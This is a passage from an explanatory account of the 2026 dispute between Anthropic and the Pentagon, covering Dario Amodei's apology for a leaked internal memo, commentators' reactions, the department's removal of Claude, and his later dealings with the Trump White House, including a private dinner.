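He also called the post "an out-of-date assessment of the current situation". Parts of it were out of date, since OpenAI had changed its contract to mention purchased data and Anthropic had gone back to negotiating. But his statements about who had donated to Trump or praised him could not have become outdated in six days. To take back his claim that these were "the real reasons" for the administration's dislike, he would have had to say so separately.

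Amodei mentioned OpenAI only once in the apology, when he described its deal as one "which even OpenAI later characterized as confusing". He didn't name Altman, and he said nothing to the OpenAI employees he had called gullible.

Amodei also held his position on the dispute itself. He kept both red lines, called the designation legally unsound and said Anthropic had no choice but to go to court, which it did the following Monday. But he offered to keep supplying Claude to the military at nominal cost, with support from Anthropic's engineers, for as long as the transition took. Near the end he wrote that Anthropic had "much more in common with the Department of War than we have differences". He had told investors this almost word for word on Tuesday, before the leak, so the friendlier tone towards the Pentagon was not a response to it, although he needed that tone more by Thursday.

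Amodei had a practical reason to keep his apology vague and limit it to tone. Repeating that the administration was punishing Anthropic over praise and money would have restarted the fight he was trying to calm, and if he had said the claim was false, the government's lawyers could have quoted him in a case about whether the punishment was retaliation. The text doesn't show whether he reasoned this way or simply hadn't changed his mind.

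Amodei went a little further in an interview with The Economist. According to TBPN Digest's *Dario Amodei publicly apologizes for leaked internal memo criticizing Pentagon* (2026), a second-hand summary, he described the Friday as one of the most disorienting days in Anthropic's history. He said the post was an unpolished Slack message in the informal style he uses with employees, not a considered memo. He had already apologised to his contacts at the department and was willing to speak to others in the administration. He discussed the rival deal without naming OpenAI, referring only to another AI model provider.

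The point about Slack is a decent excuse for phrases like "Twitter morons". It excuses the substance less well, because people often write what they really think in unpolished messages to colleagues. Amodei had also told staff that he was giving them "the real reasons".

### What others made of it

Mowshowitz was the memo's most detailed defender. He thought most of it was correct technical explanation, some was supposition that was reasonable when Amodei wrote it, and a few ill-considered statements caused the trouble. He also defended the delay in apologising, writing that thirty hours was a normal time to draft such a statement, but that events moved faster than that, while everyone was "screaming 'why hasn't Dario apologized?'"

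Albergotti was harsher about Amodei's judgement. He saw little need for the memo, since Anthropic's employees already knew from the public protest how Amodei felt. That isn't quite fair, because Amodei spent much of the memo explaining what was wrong with OpenAI's safeguards, which the public statements hadn't done. But he could have explained this without the paragraph about Trump. Albergotti still thought the board would be shortsighted to replace Amodei, because he was a fast learner who was getting used to running a huge company. Some of Anthropic's investors were also complaining about his diplomacy around this time, and the leak can't have reassured them.

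Law professor Kimberly Wehle defended some of Amodei's claims in The Hill, according to Albergotti. The lines he quotes are about the danger of AI taking over decisions from Congress, the president and judges. They offer some support for the red lines but don't address what Amodei wrote about OpenAI or Trump.

Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies asked the government to let the matter pass. He was thinking of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that Google left after its staff revolted. Allen argued that Amodei had since done something rare by persuading a generation of sceptical AI researchers to support defence work, even developing autonomous weapons. He thought punishing Amodei over a leaked Slack post could drive them away again, and that the government would struggle to win them back.

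This is a good argument about the government's own interests. But it treats the memo as the offence, when Hegseth had announced the punishment before Amodei wrote it. Forgiving the memo would have removed one grievance without settling the contract dispute.

### The Pentagon stops using Claude

On 5 March, the day of the apology, the department's chief information officer told its staff to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days, or by 1 September. The order also applied to defence contractors' work for the department.

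The military still depended on Claude at the time. Axios reported that the military was using it that same night to support operations, including in Iran. Three weeks later, insiders told Axios that ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok might take months to come close to Claude in warfare, and some government officials privately wanted to keep Claude for cyber defence as well as fighting. Anthropic was also warning officials that the next big advance in AI would greatly strengthen both cyberattacks and cyber defences.

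Axios also reported that Anthropic might settle the dispute by accepting some conditions on lawful use and donating to Trump Accounts, which give $1,000 to every newborn whose parents enrol. The donation would go to children and not to a campaign, but it would presumably please Trump. Brad Gerstner, an investor in Anthropic who advises Amodei, had helped to design the accounts and could act as a go-between. The donation was under discussion three weeks after the leak of the memo in which Amodei complained that the administration disliked Anthropic for not donating to Trump.

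No such settlement brought Claude back to the Pentagon. Lin's March ruling could not bring it back either, because the *Preliminary Injunction Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) left the department free to switch suppliers. The department says it has since stopped using Claude.

### Amodei and the White House

Relations with the White House recovered faster, for a while. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would offer its new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity work. It had briefed senior officials beforehand and later gave government partners access. On 17 April, six weeks after the leak, Amodei met senior White House officials for what Anthropic called "productive and constructive" discussions about Mythos. NASA, one of the agencies that had stopped using Claude on Trump's orders, was reportedly starting to use the new model. If the memo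 had made the administration as furious as Albergotti's sources said, the anger faded quickly once Anthropic had a model the government wanted.

Members of Anthropic's team asked about seeing Trump, but the White House discouraged the idea. A senior official told Axios that Amodei was "a little too weird" for him.

By September the dispute had shifted to the pace of AI development. On the 12th Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down, and Trump rejected the idea in a series of social media posts. Two papers attacking Amodei then reached the White House.

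The first came from a political adviser to Trump who doesn't work for the White House. The adviser attacked effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with charitable giving and has close ties to AI safety research, calling it a fringe movement that cares more about shrimp than families. The adviser also named Amodei as one of the people who built the movement's network. Amodei has said he isn't a member.

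The second paper, whose origin is unclear, was a brief written for Trump in imitation of his posting style. *Amodei critics target Trump with hit piece before White House dinner* (Curi, 2026) reports that the brief accused Amodei of "a long record of attacking Trump" and "deep Democratic ties". It presented the quarrel with the Pentagon as proof that Amodei "doesn't trust President Trump".

None of the lines Axios printed from either paper quotes the memo. This is surprising for the brief, since "dictator-style praise" was an obvious phrase to show Trump. The charge of a long record of attacks might refer to the memo, but the writers had other material, since Amodei had called Trump a "feudal warlord" in 2024. Curi thought they were appealing to a president who prizes loyalty and "puts a premium on praise", which is close to what Amodei had implied in the memo.

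The brief didn't stop Trump and Amodei from having dinner at the White House on Sunday 27 September, two days after the appeals court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic. It was their first one-on-one meeting, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Goddard's *Trump Dined with the Anthropic CEO* (2026). Axios, which had broken the news of the invitation, took it as a sign that relations were improving. One of its sources explained it more modestly, saying the White House was "trying to get everyone seated at the table".

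Before the dinner, Trump had said that he and Amodei would discuss the call for a slowdown. "I'm for, 'Let's go and let's win,'" he told reporters at a golf tournament (Constantin, 2026, *Let's go and let's win*). The White House had more meetings with AI executives planned for that Tuesday, and Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown was going to an event there the same day. *Trump had private dinner with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (CBS News, 2026) described the two men as disagreeing over safeguards on the AI industry, which Amodei wanted and Trump had rejected. The dinner didn't settle the court case.
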